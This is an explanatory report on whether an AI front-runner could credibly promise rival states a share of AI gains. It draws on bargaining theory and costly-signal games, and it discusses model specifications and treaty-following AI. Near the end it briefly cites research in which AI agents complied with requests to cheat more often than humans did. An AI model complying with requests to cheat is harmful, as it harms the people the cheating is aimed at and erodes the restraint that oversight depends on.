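# How an AI leader could make promises to share the benefits credible

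## What would an AI leader be promising, and why would rivals doubt it?

Whoever gets furthest ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) may gain a large part of the world's future wealth and military strength. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how states and companies might manage the technology, have therefore asked whether the front-runner could promise others a share of these gains, and whether they would have any reason to believe it. In this report, the *leader* is the state that is ahead, or the company that is ahead together with its home state. A *rival* is a state that is behind and has to decide whether to believe the promise. The United States and China are the usual candidates, though the problem is the same whichever of them is ahead.

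Suppose the leader offers to give a rival a fifth of whatever it later earns from AI if the rival stops trying to build the most advanced systems. Racing is expensive and tempts both sides to cut corners on safety, so the rival may well do better by accepting the offer than by continuing to race. But the rival would have to give up its programme before the leader pays, and by then the leader may be strong enough to keep everything.

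### What could change hands

The fifth need not come as money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the possibilities by stage of production: the inputs to AI (computing power, data, skilled people, know-how), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds such as a share of company profits or tax revenue. A shorter summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis gives examples, including a common pool of computing power modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. A rival great power would probably also want security guarantees and a say in the leader's decisions.

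| What the leader offers | Example | If the leader changes its mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | A share of AI profits or tax revenue | Payments stop; the rival keeps what it already has |
| Access to models | Use of a model that runs on the leader's servers | The leader switches the access off |
| Computing power | Cloud time, or chips shipped abroad | Cloud time ends; chips on the rival's soil stay there |
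| Security guarantees | A pledge to defend the rival, or never to attack it | The leader ignores the pledge |
| A say in decisions | A seat on the body that approves new models | The leader overrules or dissolves the body |

Access to models is the easiest of these to adjust. The leader can offer a model that is one to three generations old, slow it down, limit it to a field such as medicine, or monitor every request. Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is a much bigger step, because nobody can take back a copy.

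The distinction between *benefit sharing* and *power sharing* matters for any such bargain. Benefit sharing gives others gains from AI that leave the balance of power roughly as it was, such as cheap medicines, aid or monitored use of a model. Power sharing gives them technology, assets or decision rights that change the balance. The line between the two is blurry. A fifth of the profits sounds like benefit sharing, but it becomes power sharing if the profits are enormous and the rival can spend its part on an army.

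Benefit sharing is easier for the leader to offer than power sharing, but harder for the rival to rely on. A rival that has closed its AI programme in exchange for medicines has little left to bargain with if the medicines stop. Dennis and colleagues note that a state that has planned around such benefits may be more vulnerable if the leader withdraws them than if it had never received them. Power sharing would give the rival something it could keep, but Dennis and colleagues also point to models of AI competition in which shared technology brings the laggard close enough to winning that it joins a race it would otherwise have sat out.

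### The commitment problem

The leader's promise differs from an ordinary trade deal because the leader may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to get its way against all others and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026) use a similar definition in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could reassure other states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They call a commitment credible when the other side believes the promiser will keep it. A *commitment device* is a step taken now that makes breaking the promise later impossible or damaging to the promiser, such as handing valuable assets to a third party who returns them only if the promiser keeps the promise.

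In an example with invented numbers, AI is worth 100 to a leader that nobody races, but a race would waste so much that the leader could expect only 60 and the rival 10. Under the offer of a fifth, the leader gets 80 and the rival 20, so both prefer the deal to a race. If the leader had to choose today, it would keep its word, because a breach would lose the leader trade and allies and might lead to a conflict. If that penalty is 50, cheating yields 50 and honesty yields 80. Once the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, the penalty drops to about zero, so cheating yields about 100 and honesty still yields 80. The rival can foresee this, so it values the promised 20 at zero and races for the 10 it can expect. Both sides end up with less than the deal would have given them.

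The reasoning goes back to "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, illustrates the argument with a strong state that has an 80% chance of winning. The weak state could hand over roughly 80% of the expected spoils, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon found that such settlements fail mainly because states hide and misrepresent their strength and resolve, or because they cannot bind themselves to respect the settlement afterwards.

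Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a shift in power can wreck a bargain even between states that know everything about each other, only because the state that gains power may later be better off breaking it. A sincere AI leader could therefore open its files, convince a rival that it means its promise today, and still fail to convince the rival that it will keep the promise if its interests change.

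### What leaders have promised by December 2026

No leader appears to have offered a rival a stated share of the gains from AI. What exists is a good deal vaguer.

Companies have included benefit sharing in their statements of purpose. As Dennis and colleagues record, OpenAI listed "broadly distributed benefits" first among the principles of its 2018 charter, and Google DeepMind describes its mission as ensuring that AI benefits everyone. Neither statement specifies an amount or a date, or gives a foreign government a claim it could take to court.

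Governments have made somewhat more concrete promises, mostly to poorer countries. China made "shared benefits" one of the three fundamental principles of its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, with support for AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. A later government can drop these policy statements and aid pledges. Both countries also use them to win partners in their contest with each other, so they give little evidence of how the leader would treat a rival.

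The closest thing to a legal duty comes from human rights law. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues on moral grounds that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, which repeats the idea. Only the covenant is a treaty, and it binds the states that have ratified it. China has ratified it, but the United States has only signed. Even for the states it binds, Article 15 does not specify what share of the benefits anyone is owed.

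Earlier sharing schemes also give rivals reason to doubt such a promise. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) finds that these schemes have had mixed results and rarely reduced imbalances of power. In global health, poorer countries have let researchers use their genetic resources, such as samples that go into pandemic products, but have usually not received the benefits they were meant to get in return.

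The talks between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 were the obvious place for a real offer to share the benefits of AI, but neither side made one. During Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, the two governments set up a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". The purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which does not commit either side to sharing the benefits. The terms of the incident channel were also unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

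Presidents Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, edited by Xiong (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement covers only military uses and would not require the AI leader to share any of its income from AI.

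Nothing on this list obliges a leader to share its gains with a rival, and recent American policy points away from stronger obligations. At the United Nations in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) notes in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. He opposed global AI rules again in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the possible strains on the détente. Beijing could reasonably see those curbs as a reason to doubt that Washington would one day share the benefits of AI.

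A ratified treaty would be better than all this, though perhaps not by much. States keep treaties partly because others can punish a breach by cutting trade or military cooperation. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, have no reason to fear such punishment.

### Could anyone become that dominant?

Whether such an advantage is attainable is in dispute, and the dispute is mostly about speed and about nuclear weapons.

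Those who expect dominance think a small lead could grow. AI systems already help to build their successors, so the side with the better systems may improve faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of such views, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if progress becomes fast enough. Proponents also argue that advanced AI would produce new weapons, or cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation.

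*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this view into a formal model and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, D is the destruction if that fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. Take D as 100 and I as 1. If a strike works one time in ten, the prize has to exceed 910, and if it works nine times in ten, about 12 is enough. Fear of retaliation therefore keeps the peace for as long as π is small. The model has no such brake in the AI race, because the first side to build human-level AI that obeys it dominates the other in every domain.

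Doubters reject that last step. A rival would still have its missile submarines when the leader finished training a model. Patell and Guest, who survey the doubts, stress that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and that several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. They consider it far from clear that this is possible. Delaney nevertheless gives a country that alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had looked into the same question replied with a figure below 10%, arguing that hardly any of the imagined weapons would reliably remove an enemy's ability to strike back.

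*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence would survive in some scenarios and fail in others. Its best evidence is the slow pace of defence procurement. The United States began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI speeds up science considerably, an opponent could find a weakness in such a system long before anyone can redesign it.

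Those who doubt that an AI leader could escape nuclear retaliation have the stronger argument, at least for the first years of a lead. But the threat of retaliation makes the sharing promise less credible than one might hope, because a rival would use nuclear weapons to save its existence but is unlikely to use them to collect an unpaid fifth of the leader's AI profits. A leader could therefore be well short of a decisive strategic advantage and still be rich and self-sufficient enough to stop paying.

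### Why the rival's belief matters

The rival has to decide before anyone knows who is right, so its decision depends on what it believes, and the deal can fail even if the danger is not real. In the earlier offer of a fifth, let *q* be the rival's estimate of the probability that the leader becomes dominant and breaks the deal. If the rival stood to lose only the payment, the deal would be worth 20(1 − *q*), which beats the 10 from racing as long as *q* is below one half. But a state that fears for its survival might count being at the mercy of a hostile, dominant leader as a loss of 100. The deal is then worth 20(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, and the rival should refuse once *q* passes one in twelve. If the rival is convinced that the leader would abuse any dominance it got, even a 10% chance of dominance is too much.

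Rivals may also overestimate the state power behind a company. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman play at the board game Go. It was built by DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The writers consistently treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. If a company promises on its own account to share benefits, foreign governments may still judge it by its home state's record.

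A rival's uncertainty can also help the leader. The rival may doubt that dominance is possible, that this leader is on course for it, or that the leader would use it to crush anyone, and each doubt reduces the reassurance the rival needs. If the rival expects to catch up after some years, the promise has to hold only until then.

The leader itself would benefit from being believed, because this could reduce the risk of a preventive attack. Patell and Guest argue that a state which expects to lose its sovereignty might strike first to stop the leader's AI programme, even at the risk of nuclear war. Estimates of how likely this is vary widely, and some people who replied to Delaney thought it remote, since other governments may see advanced AI as a commercial product for a long time. For a leader that takes the risk seriously, a believable promise is a form of self-defence. Patell and Guest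 compare it with points in the Cold War when the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. Delaney adds that a rival whose alternative was nuclear war would find a guaranteed share of the abundance AI might bring very attractive, if the leader could find a way to guarantee it.

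## Does paying a price now prove anything about conduct after dominance?

Even if nobody can force the leader to keep its promise later, it can take steps today to show that it is sincere. It could spend heavily on safeguards, for example, or commit itself so publicly that breaking its word would be humiliating. Political scientists call such steps *costly signals*, and the hope is that a sincere state will accept losses or risks that a bluffer would not. They developed the theory mainly for threats, where a state wants to convince an enemy that it will fight. An AI leader has to convince a rival that it will hold back, which is harder to prove by spending money.

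### Four ways to pay

The basic distinction comes from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A state can *tie its hands* by arranging a penalty that it suffers only if it breaks its word, or *sink costs* by spending something now that it cannot recover whatever it does later. Fearon's main example of tied hands is the *audience cost*, the penalty voters impose on a government that goes back on a public commitment. The usual example of a sunk cost is the expense of mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, no state bluffs with either, and tying hands works better on average for the state that does it, though it also raises the risk of war.

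Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling. Tied hands are a commitment because they change what the state will want to do later. A sunk cost does not change that later choice, and at most others can learn something from it about the state that incurred it.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when the state pays and in whether payment depends on its conduct. A state pays a sunk cost now and unconditionally, while it pays for tied hands later and only if it breaks its word. Varying timing and conditionality separately adds two more kinds. The state pays *instalment costs* in the future whether or not it keeps its word. It pays *reducible costs* now and recovers the money if it keeps its word.

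| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | What keeping the promise changes | An AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost | Now | Nothing | The leader spends a billion dollars on training its models to refuse to help attack other countries |
| Instalment cost | Later, in stages | Nothing | The leader commits itself to paying the engineers who will maintain those safeguards |
| Reducible cost | Now | The leader gets its money back | The leader places AI chips in escrow, with a third party that returns them if it behaves |
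| Tied hands | Later | The leader never has to pay | The leader vows in public to use AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty |

In 2023, CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four kinds to AI. Its examples of tied hands include policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies.

Real signals usually combine different kinds of cost. When the United States stations nuclear weapons in an allied country, building the storage is a sunk cost and running the base is an instalment cost. Quek puts the special infrastructure at $384 million and the upkeep of one base at roughly $260 million a year. Spending is a weaker signal if the state would have spent the money anyway. The billion dollars of safeguards in the table would be a poor signal because, as Patell and Guest note, AI developers and governments already want models that follow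 their instructions.

Quek's examples of reducible costs all come from threats. A state that builds bomb shelters reduces its losses in a later war, so it recovers the cost of the shelters by fighting. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence also picked up an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and this report was among the last that Nikita Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a settlement. Patell and Guest reverse the idea for AI, where the leader would have to recover its costs by not attacking.

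### The aggressive leader pays too

In the appendices of *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest put all four kinds of cost into one small game, which they adapt from Fearon and from Robert Powell. The players are a leader on its way to a decisive strategic advantage and a rival that could start a preventive war to stop it. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, while the rival knows only the odds. The game has three steps:

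1. The leader chooses a signal of size *m*.
2. The rival sees *m* and decides whether to go to war. If it does, the game ends.
3. If there was no war, the leader gains its decisive strategic advantage and either dominates the rival or holds back.

A war costs each side *c*. If the leader dominates the rival, the rival loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*, so it would rather fight than be at the leader's mercy. An aggressive leader gains *V* from domination and a restrained one gains nothing. Peace counts as zero for both sides. The kinds of signal differ only in when the leader loses *m*:

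| Signal | Leader's result if there is war | If an aggressive leader dominates | If the leader holds back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Instalment cost | −*c* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Reducible cost | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | 0 |
| Tied hands | −*c* | *V* − *m* | 0 |

Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating its rival, the rival would lose 100, and each side would lose 20 in a war. The rival announces that it will leave the leader alone only if the leader first gives up 30. An aggressive leader would agree, because giving up 30 and later dominating leaves it with 70, while refusing means a war and a loss of 20. A restrained leader, which would not go on to dominate, would lose 30 by agreeing and only 20 by fighting, so it would refuse. The rival would then end up fighting the leader that meant no harm.

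Changing the price does not help. A restrained leader will pay at most 20 to avoid the war, because the war costs it 20 and it does not plan to exploit its dominance afterwards. An aggressive leader will pay up to 120, because avoiding the war saves it 20 and gives it the chance to gain 100. An aggressive leader would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would. The game has no *separating equilibrium*, meaning a stable outcome in which the two types behave differently and so reveal which type they are. If both pay, the rival's estimate of the leader's intentions does not change.

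Threats work differently from promises of restraint. If two states threaten war over an island but only one really cares about it, that state gains more from being believed and will give up more to be believed. When states promise restraint, the one that intends to cheat gains most from being believed.

Instalments, like sunk costs, do not prove how the leader will behave after dominance, because it owes them however it behaves. A state may also stop paying, as Quek observes, so a signal built on future instalments can itself need tied hands to support it. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could cancel its instalments without much fear of the consequences.

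That leaves the two contingent costs. With tied hands, an aggressive leader compares *V* − *m* from dominating with 0 from holding back. If the penalty is 30, domination still yields 70 and the promise is worthless. If the penalty is 100, domination yields nothing, so the leader has no reason to break its word. The general condition is

$$m \ge V$$

and it is the same for reducible costs. Both types of leader accept such a penalty, because the alternative is war, and the rival still cannot tell which type it faces. But it no longer needs to know, because an aggressive leader would hold back too.

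Tied hands would reveal the leader's type in one case. An aggressive leader may worry that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will catch up and endanger it. Let *r* be the loss it would suffer as a result. If *r* is larger than the cost of war, and the penalty is at least *V* + *c*, which is 120 here, the aggressive leader would rather fight at once than accept a penalty that stops it from using its power. Only a restrained leader would then sign, so the rival could tell the two types apart, but it would learn that a leader was aggressive by ending up in a war with it. Sunk costs cannot separate the two types even in this case.

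The game is about the rival's survival, and a promise to share money is easier to secure. In the earlier example, where the promised share was a fifth, the leader would gain 20 by keeping it, so a penalty of 20 would be enough if the leader still felt it after becoming dominant. A rival that fears domination as well as non-payment needs the larger penalty, because a leader that dominates it can also stop paying.

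### The penalty has to survive the shift in power

Both *m* and *V* have to be measured at the moment of dominance, when both are likely to differ from their values today. Penalties that are large now may be trivial to a leader that has become dominant, which Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*. Suppose AI multiplies the leader's economy by ten and the gain from domination grows with it. *V* then rises from 100 to 1,000, and a penalty that the parties fixed at 100 equals only a tenth of it.

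Audience costs are especially likely to shrink. A dominant leader need not fear punishment from abroad, and it may not face much at home either. Patell and Guest see no clear reason why American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. They accept that a leader gives something up if it rules as a tyrant when it could prosper as an admired country, and that voters might resent a breach more if the government had already wasted money on proving its sincerity. But Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to make a promise credible.

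The United States could make breaking its promises more politically damaging at home by requiring the president to consult Congress before using force. Patell and Guest show how easily AI operations could fall outside such a law. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 Senate bill that never became law, would have covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. The rules on covert action also allow the president, in "extraordinary circumstances", to inform only eight senior members of Congress and to renew that restriction. Congress might not learn of an operation in time to object, and voters cannot punish a breach they do not know about.

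### The people in charge may change

A penalty that would restrain the present government may not restrain the next one. In the game, the leader is either restrained or aggressive throughout, but governments lose elections, officials leave, and people who have never held overwhelming power may come to like it. Patell and Guest call this the *type-shift problem*. They add that rivals may assume the worst because nobody has seen how these officials would behave with that much power.

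In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro mention two cases that fit this worry. After defeating Austria and France, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory and worked to convince the other powers that Germany wanted nothing more. This helped delay an alliance between France and Russia, until his successors undid the effect. In 2003 the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi asked for and received assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him, and then gave up his nuclear programme. The United States intervened against his regime in 2011, under a different president. Whether that broke the assurance is arguable, but a rival deciding whether to disarm in return for an AI leader's promise would surely remember the intervention.

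To model the problem, Patell and Guest let a restrained leader turn aggressive with probability *p* before it becomes dominant. The rival then loses *pV*<sub>B</sub> on average by waiting and *c* by going to war, so it waits only if

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

If the rival would lose 20 from a war and 100 from being dominated by the leader, *p* can be as high as 0.2. That limit is low. If the chance of a change for the worse is 5% a year, the cumulative chance passes 0.2 in the fifth year, and AI dominance could easily take longer than that. The formula also assumes the rival is sure that the leader is restrained today. If the rival thinks there is a one in ten chance that the leader is already prepared to cheat, the limit on the chance of later changes falls to about 0.11.

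This limit applies only if the changed leader would gain more than *m* from domination. Suppose the penalty is 100. A new government that values domination at 100 is aggressive, but the penalty still deters it because it would gain nothing on net. If the new government values domination at 150, it will accept the penalty and dominate the rival anyway. A larger penalty therefore protects against changes of government as well as present bad faith, and the rival has to worry only about the chance of a government so aggressive that the penalty would not stop it.

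The game also takes it as certain that the leader will become dominant, but the formula is easy to extend to a rival that has doubts. If *d* is the chance that dominance comes at all, the rival loses *dpV*<sub>B</sub> on average by waiting, and it holds off as long as

$$p \le \frac{c}{d\,V_B}$$

If the rival puts the chance of dominance at 40%, the limit on *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5. At 20% or less, the rival would not start a war even if it were certain that a dominant leader would abuse its position. The extension assumes that the rival loses nothing if the leader falls short of dominance, which favors the leader.

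It is easier to persuade a rival not to start a war than to give up its own AI programme. Under the earlier offer of a fifth, the rival preferred to keep racing once the chance of domination passed one in twelve. If the leader has a 40% chance of dominance, the rival reaches that point when *p* is only about 0.21. A leader could therefore do enough to prevent an attack and still fail to make its sharing promise believable.

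Patell and Guest suggest two partial remedies for the type-shift problem. The leader could appoint people with a record of restraint to key posts, and it could keep talking to the rival, so that each round of talks gives fresh evidence of the leader's current aims. The appointments may be weak evidence, since an official's record dates from before the country became dominant.

### Evidence from threats

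Most research on costly signals is about whether people believe threats. Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 (10 meant extremely costly), and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

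| Kind of cost | Average rating, cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

A high sunk cost made the threat clearly more believable than no cost, and so did a high penalty for backing down. Raising instalment costs from 0 to 10 also made it more believable, but the increase was small enough to be chance. Low costs helped only when they were reducible, and Quek concludes that only reducible costs can improve credibility at low cost.

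The first column casts some doubt on that conclusion. A cost of zero should mean the same thing under any label, yet the ratings in that column range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone seems to have shifted ratings by more than a point. Reducible costs start with the lowest rating of the four. Even at a cost of 2 they rate no higher than tied hands, and at a cost of 10 the two are almost equal. If the result carried over to AI, it would slightly favour contingent penalties over sunk costs, but it would not favour escrow over a public pledge.

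People also respond, though not very consistently, to sunk costs from which they should infer little. In Quek's earlier games, which used real incentives, participants assigned a strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were no more likely to back down. Elected politicians seem to read the signals much as the public does. In an experiment with members of Israel's Knesset, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that both sunk costs and tied hands changed how politicians and ordinary citizens judged a country's resolve. An AI leader's spending might therefore reassure some foreign officials even though, by the logic of the game, it should not. It would reassure them whether or not the leader was sincere, so a rival has good reason to train its analysts to discount such spending.

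Historical evidence gives less support to sunk costs as a signal. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) used data on foreign nuclear deployments from 1950 to 2000 to test whether a nuclear power protects an ally better by announcing a defence commitment, which ties its hands, or by also stationing weapons on the ally's soil, which sinks costs. In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser report that having a nuclear-armed ally did more to prevent armed conflict, and that stationing weapons on the ally's soil added little. This is evidence that a public commitment can itself deter attacks, although nuclear powers choose their allies and may sign treaties mostly with countries they would have defended anyway.

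Troops abroad can deter an attack if there are enough of them to affect the fighting. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) compares Korea in 1949, when a substantial American force was in the South and the North did not attack, with 1950, when only a small force was there and the North did. The larger force made a quick victory less likely, whereas the small one added little deterrent beyond the prospect of American deaths. An AI leader could infer that a step which changes what the rival or the leader is able to do will count for more than one that only imposes a loss on the leader.

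The historical evidence that audience costs matter is weak. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had been crucial in any of them. Governments also dislike creating these costs. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, finds that states and their leaders have generally avoided tying their hands, during the Cold War and since, because they want to stay flexible. A penalty equal to the whole value of dominance would reduce their flexibility far more than the commitments they have avoided.

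### Evidence from promises of restraint

Applying these findings to an AI leader is risky, because measures that make threats believable can make promises of restraint less believable. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, calls this the assurance dilemma. A state that builds up its ability to hurt others also gives them reason to think it will hurt them whatever they do. Brown University's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) describes the political scientist Reid Pauly's study of the problem in the Iranian nuclear negotiations. Pauly points out that a target has little reason to give in unless it believes that giving in will spare it.

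Cebul and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on promises of this kind, with 1,028 Americans in March 2018. The participants played advisers to the United States in an imagined crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkaku Islands, and promised peaceful relations in return. Participants were randomly told that either China or the United States was militarily superior in the region. They also read either that China had kept a territorial bargain with Vietnam for five years or that it had pressed Vietnam for more after making the bargain. They then judged on a five-point scale whether China would still challenge American forces if it got the islands.

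Greater Chinese power made the promise less believable by 0.18 points and China's threat more believable by 0.40. A record of restraint made the promise more believable by 0.34 points, had no noticeable effect on the threat, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist the demand. This is mildly good news for an AI leader, since a good record helped the promise more than greater power hurt it, and helped a strong China about as much as a weak one.

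The effects were modest, though. Belief in the promise rose from a little below the middle of the scale to just above it, so even after five years of good behaviour the average participant was close to undecided. The version of the scenario in which China broke its bargain with Vietnam also made China more aggressive, and people may have reacted more to the aggression than to the broken bargain. And even with regional military superiority, China still faced an America that could hit back.

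The evidence is mixed on whether voters punish leaders who break promises of peace. Cebul and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Levy and others in which Americans disapproved of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out, but a later attempt to replicate the finding failed. Voters would probably be more forgiving of a president who broke a promise to share AI profits with a rival, because that president would be keeping money at home rather than taking the country into a fight.

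## What must a commitment be like to outlast dominance?

The penalties that restrain a leader today may not restrain it once it is dominant, and a later government may not share its predecessor's intentions. To survive both changes, a promise needs a step the leader cannot reverse, but irreversibility alone is not enough. A lasting commitment has to meet four conditions, and each can fail in a simple way.

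| Condition | How a commitment fails without it |
| --- | --- |
| The leader cannot undo the step | A new parliament repeals the law that ordered the payments |
| The leader cannot replace what it gave up | The leader gives away its best AI chips, and its AI designs better ones within a year |
| The leader cannot grow so rich or strong that the penalty stops mattering | The leader forfeits a deposit of $100 billion and earns it back in a week |
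| Those who hold the remedy can still see a breach and act on it | Inspectors discover the breach after a cyberattack has locked them out of the machines they were meant to switch off |

A device can meet three of these four conditions and still be useless. For example, nobody can restore a chip factory that the leader has blown up, but the leader can build another. Other devices do not need all four. If a rival already holds a copy of a model's weights, its access does not depend on an inspector or on a penalty that the leader could outgrow. The rival still has to worry that the leader will soon have a much better model, which would leave the copy worth little.

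Steps also differ in what stops the leader from reversing them. *Legal irreversibility* means that a rule forbids the reversal, as in a treaty with no exit clause. It lasts only as long as the leader obeys the courts or fears the other parties. *Material irreversibility* means that the leader could reverse the step, but doing so would be slow or expensive, like moving a large data centre home from another continent. Advanced AI would probably weaken this kind, because cheap automated labour would make rebuilding easier. *Physical irreversibility* means that nobody can reverse the step, as with published model weights. Dominance does little to weaken physical irreversibility, but it may help the leader find a substitute for whatever it gave up.

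### Taking the option away

The most direct way to make a promise last is to make breaking it impossible. Patell and Guest call a step that does this a *foreclosure guarantee*. If one worked, nobody would have to detect and punish a breach, so becoming too powerful to punish would not free the leader from its promise. The promise would depend on whether the leader could undo the restriction or build something equivalent that lacked it.

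Such a guarantee can be useful without being perfect. In the earlier game, even if the rival expected a dominant leader to attack if able, it would not start a preventive war as long as the guarantee had at most a one in five chance of failing.

A sharing deal needs more than an AI that refuses to conquer anyone, because the leader could still stop paying. The guarantee would also have to cover the payments, and the rival could accept at most a one in twelve chance of failure.

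### Rules written into the AI

A *model specification* is a document that describes how a developer wants its AI to behave, and the developer trains the AI to follow it. The United States has already pledged to respect other states' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest suggest writing that principle into the specifications of American AI systems. The government could make the principle harder to remove by requiring a public procedure for changes, auditing any removal, and letting very few people use unrestricted versions.

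These rules would somewhat delay and embarrass a government that wanted to misuse its AI. But the leader controls both the model spec and the training, so it can remove the rules whenever it likes. A model spec is therefore more like a public pledge than a binding constraint. It would become a foreclosure guarantee only if every AI system the leader controls refused to help violate another state's sovereignty, whoever gave the order.

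*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes something more ambitious. It adapts the idea of law-following AI, the subject of a 2025 workshop whose proceedings O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) published as *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions except where they would breach a particular treaty. In the simplest version, it would reason through the question in writing before it acted:

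1. The agent checks whether its goal, or any step in its plan, might conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant clause and considers what the clause could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body, and it ranks the possible interpretations.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
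5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for a lawful alternative.

Maas and Olasunkanmi think such agents could make promises to share future AI benefits "nearly irrevocable". The treaty could also be far longer than the ones diplomats usually write, because the agents could read all of it. It could include different duties for each party, rules for individual military bases, and clauses that take effect only when a certain technology appears. With a similar clause, a leader could agree now to raise the rival's share if AI income passes some threshold.

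The proposal also responds to a danger that AI creates. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and some fear prosecution. An AI agent loyal only to its government lacks these restraints. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. A rival may therefore have more to fear from a leader that has replaced many of its soldiers and officials with AI, even if the leader's intentions are unchanged.

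A refusal rule, though, doesn't stop a government from breaking a sharing promise by doing nothing. If the government never tells an agent to send the money, no agent has anything to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi allow for treaties that compel actions as well as forbid them, but the AI would then need control of the leader's funds and authority to pay without an order, which few governments would want to give it.

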